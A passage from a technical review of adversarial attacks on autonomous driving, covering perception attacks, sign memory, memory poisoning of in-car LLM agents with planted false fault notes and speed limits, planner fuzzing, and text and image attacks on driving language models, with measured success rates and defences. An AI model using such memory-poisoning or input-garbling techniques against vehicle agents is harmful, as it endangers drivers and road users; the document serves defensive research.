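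Filtering the image before it reaches the detector can weaken an attack, but it can also introduce errors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used recorded video to test how well the model in Openpilot estimates the distance to the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres. Randomly resizing and padding the image reduced this to 5 metres but introduced errors of 10 to 24 metres for cars more than 40 metres away. With only mild random noise, which the model handled well by itself, this filter raised the error at close range from 0.3 to 4.5 metres. A defence that is always on causes such errors on every trip, while attacks are presumably rare. Blurring the image slightly did less harm and helped with stop signs, but it left an error of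 26 metres under the strongest attack.

An alternative is to leave the image unaltered and raise an alarm when it looks wrong. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly in 0.16 milliseconds each, while its closest competitor classified 98.1 per cent correctly in 0.26 milliseconds each. But they tested it only on the three attacks they had trained it on, not against an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

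The detector's false alarm rate also needs a larger test. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 600, or one every half minute at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop, in which case frequent false alarms would cause needless stops in traffic. They did not connect the detector to a driving model, so its effect on the driving score is unknown.

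Measurements of how well combining sensors protects against attacks are mixed. When Xie and colleagues attacked only the camera input of a model that fuses camera and lidar, it still scored 0.20 for cars, and the score fell to zero only when they attacked both sensors. They give no score for the fused model without an attack, so the exact benefit is unclear. In *ATLAS*, where only the lidar was attacked, the one fused detector did little better than the basic lidar detector. It accepted 37 per cent of phantoms in the hardest test, compared with 32 per cent for the lidar detector, and missed 68 to 100 per cent of the vehicles the attack tried to hide, compared with 77 to 100 per cent. Transfuser still crashed when its camera images were heavily blurred, even though its lidar was undisturbed.

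One explanation is that these models blend their sensors instead of comparing them. If the model relies mainly on the sensor under attack, the other one cannot correct it, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues require the attacked sensor to be dominant in many of their chains. Xie and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a separate check that flags a conflict when the camera and the lidar disagree. Such a check would also need a way to handle disagreements that no attack caused, for example in fog or when a dark object reflects little laser light.

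Zhang, Panse and colleagues added a small memory to one lidar detector so that it could check the current scan against an expectation built from earlier ones. This improved ordinary detection and reduced the success of hiding attacks in all six settings, though by less than five percentage points. But phantom attacks became more successful in five of the six settings, with the success rate rising from 24 to 30 per cent in one case. An analyst should therefore credit this defence only in chains that begin with a hidden object.

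A map could stop a hidden-sign attack completely, because a car does not need to detect a stop sign that is already on its map. Zhang, Luo and colleagues treat the absence of map data as a condition for chains that start with a misread sign. That is a reasonable inference from how such cars work, but none of these experiments measured how often a map check prevents a violation, or how often an outdated map causes one. Temporary signs are harder to check against a map. In the roadworks example, a map that gives the limit as 80 km/h would contradict a genuine message as well as the forged one.

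## Memory: whether the error is kept

A false detection may last only a second, but a car that stores it can act on it for much longer. Memory can also defeat an attack that hides a stop sign, if the car has already stored the sign. An analyst therefore has to find out which memory stores the error and what clears it.

| Memory | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Object track | The position and motion of a nearby object | Usually less than 3 seconds without a new detection |
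| Remembered sign | The type and location of a sign | Until the car passes the location |
| Map | Roads, and often signs and speed limits | Until someone updates the map |
| Agent's long-term store | Preferences, facts and notes from earlier trips | Until the agent or a person changes or deletes the entry |

There is little evidence on whether maps keep errors. Eslami and Yu warn that corrupted map data on a server could misroute many cars at once. They describe their experiment with the false 40 km/h limit as a test of corrupted map or infrastructure information, but they gave the limit directly to the agent, so the experiment did not test whether a map would store such an error or how long it would stay there. Researchers have measured the persistence of errors much more closely in remembered signs and agents' long-term memory.

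### Remembered signs in four commercial cars

In their study of commercial sign recognition, Wang and colleagues tested whether cars remembered signs. They showed a parked car a real roadside sign for one to three seconds, removed it, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot and watched the dashboard. A car that remembered a stop sign kept displaying the symbol until it had passed the spot, while a car that remembered a speed limit displayed the limit as it passed.

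Three of the four models kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it was visible for one second and followed by a 60-second wait. Nobody tested a longer wait, so the sign may stay in memory for much longer. The fourth model, which recognises stop signs but not speed limits, never kept the sign in memory.

Wang and colleagues tested three published methods of hiding signs, known as RP2, SIB and FTE. They used each method to build patterns against two public detectors, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. They tried these on the stop-sign recognition of two cars and the speed-limit recognition of three, with three runs for each of the 30 combinations. The attack failed in all three runs for 28 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, both of which involved the stop sign in the same car. That car still recognised all the altered speed-limit signs.

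The results for individual cars only weakly support the idea that sign memory caused the failures. The car without sign memory resisted all six attacks, and the only car that an attack fooled had sign memory. Differences between the cars' detectors could also explain this pattern, and four cars are too few to separate the two causes. Maps cannot explain the failures, because the signs stood temporarily on a car park roof and no map would have included them.

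The low test speed also made it easier for the cars to detect the signs. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, at which a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. If one correct detection is enough to store the sign, a slow car has many more chances to make one. The tests are therefore weak evidence that the same attacks would fail at ordinary speeds. The researchers also recorded only what the dashboard displayed, not whether any car braked.

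### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Sign memory affects hidden and fake signs in opposite ways. Suppose a car can detect a sign from a distance *d*, drives at speed *v*, and must detect the sign for a time *t* to store it. The car covers *vt* in that time, so the approach contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) segments, each long enough for the car to store a sign. Let *f*ⱼ be the probability that the attack works in segment *j*.

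A hiding attack has to work in every segment, because one failure puts the sign into memory:

P(sign stays hidden) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

A fake sign has to work in only one segment. It fails overall only if it fails in all of them, so:

P(fake sign enters memory) = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

With five segments and a probability of 0.5 in each, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, and the fake sign with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9 per cent. A test that averaged over single frames would rate both attacks at 50 per cent.

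Both formulas treat the segments as independent, which is doubtful when the pattern, the light and the detector stay the same throughout the approach. If an attack worked either in all the segments or in none, both probabilities would be 50 per cent. The car tests suggest that dependence is strong. At 5 mph and with a storage time of one second, the last 30 metres contain about 13 segments. An attack with an independent 90 per cent chance of working in each segment would hide the sign on only about a quarter of approaches, yet two attacks hid it three times out of three.

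Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to attacks on the detectors those attacks were designed to fool. For RP2, the sign was hidden in 42 per cent of frames in the nearest 5-metre stretch, then in 10, 24, 65, 99.9 and 100 per cent in successive stretches out to 30 metres. The average is 56.8 per cent. Multiplying the six rates gives 0.65 per cent, but that assumes a car needs exactly 5 metres, or 0.37 seconds at 30 mph, to store a sign.

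The real storage time is unknown, although the parked-car tests show that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the result for 20 storage times between 0.05 and 1 second, at speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Where the measured stretches differed in length from the memory segments, they raised each measured rate to the power *d*/*nvt*, where *n* is the number of stretches. The results averaged 6.6 per cent across all these cases.

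That figure estimates how often the sign never appears on the dashboard, not how often the car fails to stop. RP2 succeeds least often between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so a detection that close is too late for the car to stop at the sign. The last column below therefore multiplies only the rates for the three stretches beyond 15 metres, again treating each as one memory segment.

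| Attack | Frames hidden, averaged over distance | Sign never displayed, estimate by Wang and colleagues | Sign hidden from 30 to 15 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 65% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 99% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 1% |

By this calculation, sign memory would stop FTE in time but would do much less against RP2 and SIB at 30 mph. RP2's success at long range may have little to do with its pattern, because its target was YOLOv2, which in the earlier stop-sign study could not detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away.

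The calculated success rates are much higher for fake signs than for hiding. A fake sign made with the SIB method fooled its target detector only about a third as often as the hiding version did, but with sign memory its estimated success was 87.6 per cent, compared with 45.1 per cent for hiding. On six detectors the patterns were not designed for, the estimates were 64.2 per cent for fake signs and 12.4 per cent for hiding. These estimates come from formulas, and the tests on real cars covered only hiding.

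A defence against hiding therefore has to work in only one segment, while a defence against fake signs has to work in all of them. When the car misreads a sign, such as an 80 km/h limit as 40, it applies the limit it read in the segment nearest the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, and the limit it read in the farthest segment if they do not.

An analyst should therefore record separately how long the distortion lasts and how long the error lasts. Three of the cars stored a real sign after a one-second view. If the detector classifies a fake sign as real for that long, the error will remain after the sign is removed.

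### Writing, retrieval and use in an agent's memory

An AI agent's long-term memory can carry an error from one trip to the next. That memory can affect the vehicle in only a few steps. In *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for in-car assistants, agents record vehicle preferences from conversations, look up the relevant ones when a user makes a request, and then call the vehicle's functions. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) points out that in a shared car, a stored preference may remain after the person who expressed it has left and affect someone else.

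A false entry has to meet three conditions before it changes what an agent does, according to Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*:

- **Writing:** the harmful meaning has to survive when the agent filters, summarises or rewrites what it has read.
- **Retrieval:** the entry has to rank high enough among the stored memories when a later request arrives.
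- **Use:** the agent has to act on the entry instead of ignoring it or preferring other evidence.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can retrieve a memory entry weeks after it was written. It also describes an attack in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction.

Zang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent software and memory system, each with 1,000 harmless memories. Their attack puts false content where an agent may read it, such as on a web page. The harmful meaning reached memory in 76.1 per cent of cases, a later request retrieved an entry derived from the attack in 94.2 per cent, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 73.4 per cent. These figures should not be multiplied, because the last already covers the whole sequence and the retrieval figure includes entries that had lost their harmful part. Since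 73.4 is close to 76.1, getting the harmful meaning into memory seems to have been the main obstacle.

The three conditions also affect one another. Zang and colleagues found that when older attacks adapted their wording to improve retrieval, successful writing fell from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. The agents' own rewriting then cut retrieval from 93.1 to 77.9 per cent. An analyst who combines the writing rate from one attack with the retrieval rate from another may therefore describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

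Selective writing can be a strong barrier by itself. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the older attack AgentPoison on a personal assistant. It succeeded in 72 per cent of tests when the assistant stored text unchanged, but in only 2 per cent with Mem0, a memory system that extracts and rewrites facts. Their own attack, designed to survive rewriting, succeeded in 95 per cent of tests with Mem0. This attack takes effect only when a later request contains a trigger phrase, so a chain that relies on it needs evidence that the phrase would appear in a request made in the car.

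The table compares results from four studies of general agents. The percentages have different denominators, so they can show where attacks fail but not which attack is strongest.

| Study | Agents | Written | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues | General assistants | 76% | 94% | 73% |
| Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much* | Email and calendar assistants | 98% | 79–100% with two of four models | 60% |
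| *MemPoison* | Personal, medical and financial assistants | 91–100% | 79–98% | 77–95% |
| Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo* | Office, travel, banking and messaging agents | 61–99% | 33–90% of later tasks | 8–21% of later tasks |

The rates in the last row are low partly because they include every later task, even those for which the false entry was irrelevant. Even when the agent retrieved the false entry, it acted on the entry only about a quarter of the time in four of the five memory systems, and less often in the fifth. After Yang and colleagues adapted the attack to each system, it affected 9 to 46 per cent of later tasks.

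The attack had less effect when the memory was fuller. When the store already held about 50 earlier conversations and the tasks came from several fields, the attack affected at most about 5 per cent of later tasks. A car's assistant may also have months of conversations in memory, but many of its entries and requests concern driving, so a false note about speed could be relevant on most trips. None of the four studies measured these opposing effects in a vehicle.

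*MemPoison* cites AgentPoison as showing that a planted memory could make an autonomous-driving agent stop abruptly. However, AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the memory directly, which takes the first condition for granted. The experiment by Eslami and Yu has the same limitation.

An agent can also store a lasting error without being attacked. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes agents that turn a temporary request into a permanent default. For example, a driver might ask for gentle driving because a passenger feels sick, and the assistant might record this as a preference for every trip. Like a planted entry, this one affects later trips only if the assistant retrieves and uses it, but a check for suspicious senders would not catch it.

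### A false fault note in a driving agent

In their memory experiment, Eslami and Yu planted a note in the Personal Agent's long-term store with the claim that minor internal problems limited the car to about 45 km/h. They then ran eight driving scenarios, some routine and some urgent, with Llama 3.1 as the language model.

With the note, the Driving Strategy Agent's target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, including in the urgent scenarios. In one scenario, the target dropped from 80 to 40 km/h although the driver's request had not changed.

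The experiment does not test how notes get written to memory, because Eslami and Yu placed the note there themselves. They do not report how many other memories competed with it for retrieval, which made a large difference in the general studies. They also do not follow the agents over several trips, so the lasting drift they warn about remains a prediction.

Some of the agents' speeds were well below the 45 km/h in the note and others were above it, so the agents did not simply apply the stated limit. All the speeds were lower than before, but the experiment included no real or simulated traffic, so the link from slow driving to a collision remains untested. A note that encouraged speeding would start a different attack chain, because the safety check could reject speeds above the legal limit.

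Slowing down would be sensible if the car had a fault. The agents' mistake was trusting a note without knowing its source, so better reasoning about speed might not prevent it.

### Expiry, provenance and write controls

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists expiry, provenance, deletion and quarantine among the parts of an agent's memory system. Expiry limits how long an error can last. Zang and colleagues tested a mild form that ranks older memories lower without deleting them. Their attack succeeded in 67 to 73 per cent of cases without a defence. After 100 further sessions, it succeeded in 57 to 66 per cent if the new memories were about other subjects, and in 49 to 59 per cent if they were about the same subject.

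Deleting old entries would be more thorough, but it would also remove true ones, such as a driver's lasting preference for a longer following distance. Deleting road signs after a set time could be dangerous, because a car that waits for a minute behind a lorry might delete a stop sign from its memory while the lorry hides it. Clearing the sign only after the car has passed it avoids this problem, but also keeps a fake sign in memory until then.

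Deleting one false entry may not be enough, because agents make copies. With the adapted attacks in *MemoryDojo*, 37 to 63 per cent of retrievals that returned false content included material the agent had written or rewritten after the original attack. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* therefore calls for deletion that still works after an agent has merged or summarised its memories. This requires the agent to record which entries came from which.

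Provenance means recording where each memory came from. In a shared car, this includes who was speaking and on which trip. When Zang and colleagues labelled memories from outside sources as untrusted, their attack's success rate fell to between 51 and 56 per cent. The agents retrieved the false entries about as often as before but gave them less weight. Eslami and Yu recommend tracking which memories, perceptions and tools influenced each driving proposal, though they acknowledge that this takes extra computation. An "untrusted" label can also make an agent discount a true outside message, such as a recall notice.

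Resolving conflicts between memories worked better in the same tests, reducing the attack's success rate to between 41 and 48 per cent. This defence depends on a true memory that contradicts the false one. A car's assistant may, for instance, have no entry about the condition of the brakes until someone plants a false one. The attacker in all these tests knew nothing about the defences, so one who knew about them might do better.

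Write controls try to keep the error out of memory. Ordinary filters for malicious instructions are poorly suited to this. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that existing filters do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents that write to memory and retrieve from it more readily are easier to exploit. In tests by Torres and colleagues, one language-model filter caught 85 per cent of attacks phrased as commands but only 6 per cent of those phrased as facts or polite requests. The fault note in Eslami and Yu's experiment also reads like a fact, so a filter like this could miss it.

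Torres and colleagues built a stricter control in which a language model scores each proposed memory for its source, possible harm, contradictions and other properties. A second model checks whether the attack has manipulated the first. The control let through about 15 per cent of the false entries on average with three of the four models tested, but 77 per cent with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a further check when memories are retrieved cut the attack's overall success to below 12 per cent with the three stronger models and to 20 per cent with Llama.

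The agents lost little usefulness in these office tasks. For the agent that Torres and colleagues describe in most detail, the answer-accuracy score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models. Under a simpler write policy, however, Llama blocked many legitimate memories along with the false ones. A carmaker that runs a small model on board to save computing power could face the same problem. The checks also take time. A delay in writing a memory may not matter to the driver, but a check at retrieval delays the response to each request.

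A fixed rule that only the car's diagnostic system may record a fault could stop the planted fault note without relying on a language model to judge it. However, the assistant could not then store a real problem that the driver noticed first, such as brakes that pull to one side, until the diagnostic system also detected it.

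## Planning: whether the error changes the decision

A missed sign or a false memory matters only if it makes the planner choose a different manoeuvre. To test this, an analyst runs the planner twice from the same situation, once with the true scene or goal and once with the false one, and compares the manoeuvres. In the roadworks example, the forged message would be the only difference between the two runs. Some planners, especially those built on language models, give different answers to the same input. With these planners, the analyst has to repeat both runs and check that the difference between the true and false versions is larger than the variation within each.

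The planner's design determines where the analyst can insert the error. A rule-based planner takes a list of objects with positions and speeds, so the analyst can put the error directly into the list. An end-to-end learned planner takes camera images, so the analyst has to alter the images. Some newer models also take text and generate a short explanation before they produce a path.

### Rule-based planners that stop for nothing

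*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) describes how the rule-based planner in Apollo works. In every cycle, the planner classifies the situation, for example as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. Each kind of situation has a fixed sequence of steps; for the right turn, the car stops at the line, creeps into the junction and then drives through. A false input can therefore make the planner choose the wrong situation, or change the result of a condition within the correct one.

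In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions that make a planner too cautious. Their attacker can only add ordinary objects to the surroundings, such as cardboard boxes, parked bikes or another car. Perception works correctly, so any mistake comes from the planner.

The difficulty is to define "too cautious", since a car should stop for a box in its lane. Wan and colleagues use planning invariants, which are rules with three parts: a driving scenario, constraints on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour the planner must keep up as long as the objects meet those constraints. For following a lane, the rule is roughly:

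(static objects and pedestrians are off the road, and other vehicles are behind the car or irrelevant to its path) → the car does not stop

If a rule's conditions for continuing to drive are met but the car stops anyway, the planner has a flaw. Wan and colleagues used common driving norms to write such rules for eight scenarios, including lane changes, junctions and parking.

The testing tool PlanFuzz uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for violations. It starts from a recorded traffic situation, adds objects at random, and moves any object that breaks the constraints to a nearby position that satisfies them. Then it runs the planner, keeps the arrangements that come closest to a violation, and alters and recombines them for the next round.

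The planner's output stays the same until it switches to "stop", which makes it hard to measure how close an arrangement is to a violation. PlanFuzz therefore uses the planner's source code to identify the conditions that lead to a stop, and measures how far the numbers in them are from the point where the decision changes. If the planner stops when the free width falls below 2.11 metres, an arrangement that leaves 2.2 metres is closer to a violation than one that leaves 2.5.

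One of the flaws it found involves this condition. Apollo 5.0 kept a margin of 0.4 metres from every static obstacle, even one outside the lane. Some urban lanes are only 2.7 metres wide. With a box just beyond each edge of such a lane, the planner calculated a free width of 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres, less than the car's default width of 2.11 metres. It therefore treated the empty lane as blocked, and on a single-lane road the car stopped permanently. This flaw cannot affect a lane wider than 2.91 metres (2.11 + 2 × 0.4), so the description of an attack chain that relies on it has to include the lane width.

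PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven cause a permanent stop, one otherwise prevents the car from reaching its destination, and one causes an emergency stop. In simulations, cars stopped at an empty junction because of bikes parked off the road, or gave up a necessary lane change because of a car that was only following them.

Wan and colleagues count needless stopping as harm partly because it makes a robotaxi or delivery service useless. It can also endanger other people. They cite a Waymo car that was stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that did not block its way. Other drivers had to go around it in the oncoming lane. Emergency braking on a motorway exit could be even more dangerous. In an attack chain that ends in a collision, however, a stop is only an intermediate step.

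A smaller margin would remove the flaw and let the car through, but it would also leave less room for error when the detector misplaces a real obstacle. Applying the smaller margin only to objects outside the lane would limit that risk.

Kim and colleagues later tested Apollo 7.0 for aggressive as well as overcautious behaviour, using simulated traffic. Their tool checked for collisions, cars that stopped moving and uncompleted trips. It found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, which they traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the resulting problems disappeared without apparent side effects. Because the search deliberately favours hazardous situations, its 2.5 per cent rate of hazardous behaviour does not estimate risk on the road. The tests also exercised only 63 per cent of the planner's decision branches, so other flaws may remain.

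### High perception scores and failed manoeuvres

The planners in those tests made mistakes even with a correct view of the scene. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest perception errors that make a planner fail. In a simulator, they altered the list of detected vehicles by removing a vehicle in some frames, shifting its position or rotating it.

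The search first hid each vehicle in turn, recorded which ones the car then hit, and narrowed down the shortest gap in detection that still caused a collision. It then restored detections at random and added small position and rotation errors, keeping a change only if it raised the perception score and the car still crashed. The table gives the results when the search maximised a standard detection score, on which 1 is perfect.

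| Scenario | Missed detections | Average position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in the same lane | 148 of 475 | 6 cm | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes another | 67 of 682 | under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 22 of 728 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Turning right at a T-junction | 27 of 627 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Turning left across traffic | 1 of 390 | 6 cm | 0.98 |

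With most of these sets of errors, perception still scored above the 99th percentile of a real camera-and-lidar detector's scores on recorded drives. A developer who looked only at the score would have rated the perception as unusually good, even though the car crashed.

The left-turn crash involved only one missed detection, but that miss probably did not cause the crash by itself, because the tracker deletes a vehicle only after a full second without a detection. The position and rotation errors must have contributed. These errors clustered when the two cars were close, so the shifts just before the collision may have been larger than the 6-centimetre average.

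An attacker would find these errors hard to produce. When Sadeghi and colleagues added small random changes to them, the share of runs that still ended in a violation fell quickly. An attacker would therefore need precise control over position and timing, which a patch on a car or sign rarely gives. Such errors could also occur naturally, though rarely. The researchers had tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical errors per scenario, but that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. They could not estimate how often dangerous combinations would arise on real roads.

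The other cars in these simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the tested car, although the tested car's movement did change what it saw next. Sadeghi and colleagues found that results in these scenarios differed little from those of a full simulation. In dense traffic, another driver could prevent the collision by braking or swerving.

An analyst who replays measured perception errors through the planner should therefore keep their original timing, which a summary score discards.

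### Learned planners

In 2022, Wan and colleagues still described learned planners as experimental. Researchers have since attacked many of them, usually by altering camera images and measuring how much the output changes. In *UniAda* (2026), one fixed pattern of small pixel changes shifted both steering and acceleration in three end-to-end models. The steering error was 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than under the closest competing attack. Whether this error in the steering command would take the car out of its lane depends on how long it lasts and how soon later images correct it.

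*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tested whether images designed to fool a map-building model also affect VAD, a separate end-to-end driving model. Images that made the map-building model overlook road boundaries moved VAD's planned path by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for a conventional pixel attack. Images designed to add false boundaries moved the path by about 0.45 metres, whichever of three attacks produced them. Because these three results are so similar, it is unclear whether VAD responded to the false boundaries or to any disturbance of the image. Testing VAD on harmless changes of the same size would help show which.

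Some planners generate a set of candidate paths and choose the one with the best score. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes image attacks that target this scoring step. An analyst can record the scores of the safe and unsafe candidates with and without the distortion. These scores show how close the decision is to changing, even when the chosen path stays the same. PlanFuzz provides a similar measure for rule-based code.

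Most of these measurements are open loop, so they cannot show whether the planner would recover. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared open-loop and closed-loop results for five learned planners that were not under attack. The planner with the largest path error in the open-loop test also drove worst in closed loop, but the ranking of VAD and another strong planner, UniAD, was not consistent between the two tests. A small open-loop error is therefore weak evidence of good driving, and the same caution applies to open-loop errors caused by an attack.

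Learned planners can also fail when nobody falsifies their inputs. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), UniAD and VAD both scored above 0.8 out of 1 in steady simulated traffic, but their scores dropped notably when nearby vehicles drove adversarially. An attacker may therefore be able to disrupt a planner by driving a car near it, without altering any images.

### Models that reason in language

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning and produces a path. A typical explanation would be that the car should slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers left the camera input unchanged and garbled the accompanying text with misspellings, scrambled words and odd capitals, without changing its meaning.

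Randomly garbling the text at every step, with no search for an effective version, changed the car's path in 72 per cent of 50 closed-loop simulated clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. A path counted as changed if it deviated by at least an extra half a metre over several steps. Alpamayo 1 had roughly three or four more collisions than without the attack. The effect on Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to judge because that version often left the road even with clean text, and the attack sometimes reduced these departures.

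Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested whether the path changes when the reasoning does. In open loop, they tried up to 100 garbled versions of the text for each of 195 recorded scenes, and a separate language model judged whether the explanation had changed. The table compares scenes where the attack changed the explanation with scenes where it added more than a metre of path error.

| Version | What changed | Share of scenes | Collision rate in those scenes | Change from clean text |
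|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | Explanation | 84% | 7.7% | −0.9 points |
| Alpamayo 1 | Path | 34% | 15.6% | +5.8 points |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Explanation | 42% | 4.9% | None |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Path | 12% | 10.7% | +10.7 points |

Altering the explanation was much easier than altering the path, and it did not raise the overall collision rate for either version. Across the scenes, the two kinds of change were weakly correlated, and some large changes in path came with almost no change in the explanation. Whether an explanation is corrupted or sensible is therefore not evidence of whether the manoeuvre is safe. A monitor that checks only the explanation could raise false alarms and miss a dangerous path.

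The difference in collisions arises partly because the "path" rows include only scenes in which the path became considerably worse. The last row also covers only about 22 scenes. There is still a weak correlation. For Alpamayo 1.5, collisions rose by 1.4 points when the explanation named a different object. In a few cases the attack also made the explanation at least twice as long, which delays the output.

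Well-formed prompts with a harmful meaning had little effect on Alpamayo 1. With these prompts, the average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres, slightly below the 0.93 metres for a neutral prompt. Spelling mistakes, however, did disturb the model. An attacker who can only garble text can therefore make the driving worse but has little control over where the car goes. An attack chain that depends on a particular manoeuvre, such as a turn into oncoming traffic, would need other evidence.

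The attacker also needs to be able to change the model's text input. The main tests garbled the system and user prompts, which a person at the roadside cannot normally alter. Navigation commands are a more plausible route because they may come from speech recognition or another service. Garbling them added more than a metre of path error in about 12 per cent of scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, again with up to 100 attempts per scene. Speech recognition could introduce similar mistakes without an attacker, but they would not be selected from up to 100 attempts.

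Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested a defence that cleans the text before it reaches the model. Fixed rules put the text in lower case, remove stray characters and match misspelled words to a small vocabulary. This cut the rate of altered explanations from 84 to 43 per cent and added almost no delay. They report that it also reduced changes in the path, which matter more for safety. But the comparison appears to come from the open-loop tests, so it does not show how many collisions the cleaning would prevent. The cleaning does not protect against altered images or a well-spelled false message, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the rules. A small vocabulary might also "correct" an unusual but genuine word, such as a street name.

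### Attacks on vision-language models through the camera

Altered images can affect the decision more directly. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed image changes to mislead vision-language models about what is present, what will happen next and what to do. They had no access to the models' internal workings. The first three rows below measure the quality of answers to questions about driving scenes, and the last two measure driving.

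| Test | System | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, answer score | Dolphins | 44.9 | 34.7 |
| Open loop, answer score | DriveLM | 53.6 | 46.3 |
| Open loop, answer score | GPT-4o | 47.6 | 33.9 |
| Closed loop, simulated driving score | LMDrive | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| Closed loop, routes completed without a collision | Two small robot cars | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

The simulated car finished slightly less of its route and committed more violations. In one run it left the road and hit a fence where it had driven straight on without the attack.

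Open-loop results poorly predicted which attack would do the most damage in closed loop. AnyAttack, the strongest competing method in the open-loop question tests, lowered LMDrive's driving score by only 2.4 points. SGA hardly affected Dolphins' answers in those tests but lowered LMDrive's score by 6.4 points. The two tests used different models, and the simulated traffic varied from run to run, so closed-loop testing may explain only part of this reversal.

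The robot-car result is the strongest in the table, but it comes from a simple system. Dolphins output commands such as "keep going straight", and a second language model turned them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The cars failed five of 18 runs even without an attack. Wang and colleagues compared runs with printed patches on a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle to runs without patches, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the designed pattern from that of any conspicuous patch.

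Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, covered a simulated vehicle with an adversarial pattern and asked Dolphins about the images. The pattern produced wrong answers in 78 per cent of planning tests, 56 per cent of prediction tests and 28 per cent of perception tests. If the tests used comparable images, many of the wrong plans came with correct answers about the scene, which would be another reason not to infer a model's decision from its description of the scene.

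These results are all open loop, and the attack worked mainly when the researchers had full access to the model. The images showed the vehicle from 5 or 10 metres away. A car travelling at 30 mph cannot stop within either distance, so the error comes too late to affect whether it can stop for a stationary vehicle. The error could still make the car steer wrongly or release the brakes.

### The false speed limit

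The roadworks example depends on how a language model responds to a false fact about the road. The Driving Strategy Agent lowered its target speed in all four of Eslami and Yu's infrastructure scenarios, including a drop from 90 to 36 km/h, which is direct evidence that false information can change its decision. But the experiment leaves much of this link in the attack chain untested.

A target of 36 km/h would be reasonable if the limit really were 40, so in that case the agent passed on an error it had received. On the residential road, however, the agent may have added an error of its own by setting a target of 9 km/h, because nothing Eslami and Yu report about the "community initiatives" there seems to require such a low speed. That kind of error could also happen with a genuine message.

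In the reported tests, the agent never had evidence that conflicted with the message, such as a camera reading of a sign for 80 km/h, so the results don't show whether it trusts the message more than the car's own sensors. Each scenario also has only one reported speed before and one after, so the ordinary variation between runs is unknown.

In the other high-speed scenario, the agent's target speed was 54 km/h. If that scenario used the same false limit of 40 km/h, the target exceeded the limit the agent had supposedly accepted, yet Eslami and Yu say the safety check would pass the plan. In that case, the check must have used another source for the limit or not enforced it.

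A target speed also does not specify how quickly the car slows down. Slowing from 90 to 36 km/h takes 15 seconds and about 260 metres at a gentle 1 metre per second squared, but only 5 seconds and about 90 metres at 3 metres per second squared. The driver behind could easily respond to the gentle braking but might hit the car during the harder braking.

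## Control: whether the decision becomes dangerous motion

Once the planner has accepted the false 40 km/h limit, the control software has to turn the new target speed into braking. How the vehicle slows depends on the controller, the brakes, the tyres and the road.

### From a target speed to braking

A speed controller repeatedly compares the target speed with the measured speed and commands an acceleration that reduces the difference. A steering controller likewise compares the planned path with the measured position and steers to reduce the difference. Software usually caps both acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives Openpilot's acceleration limits as 2 metres per second squared for speeding up and 3.5 for braking.

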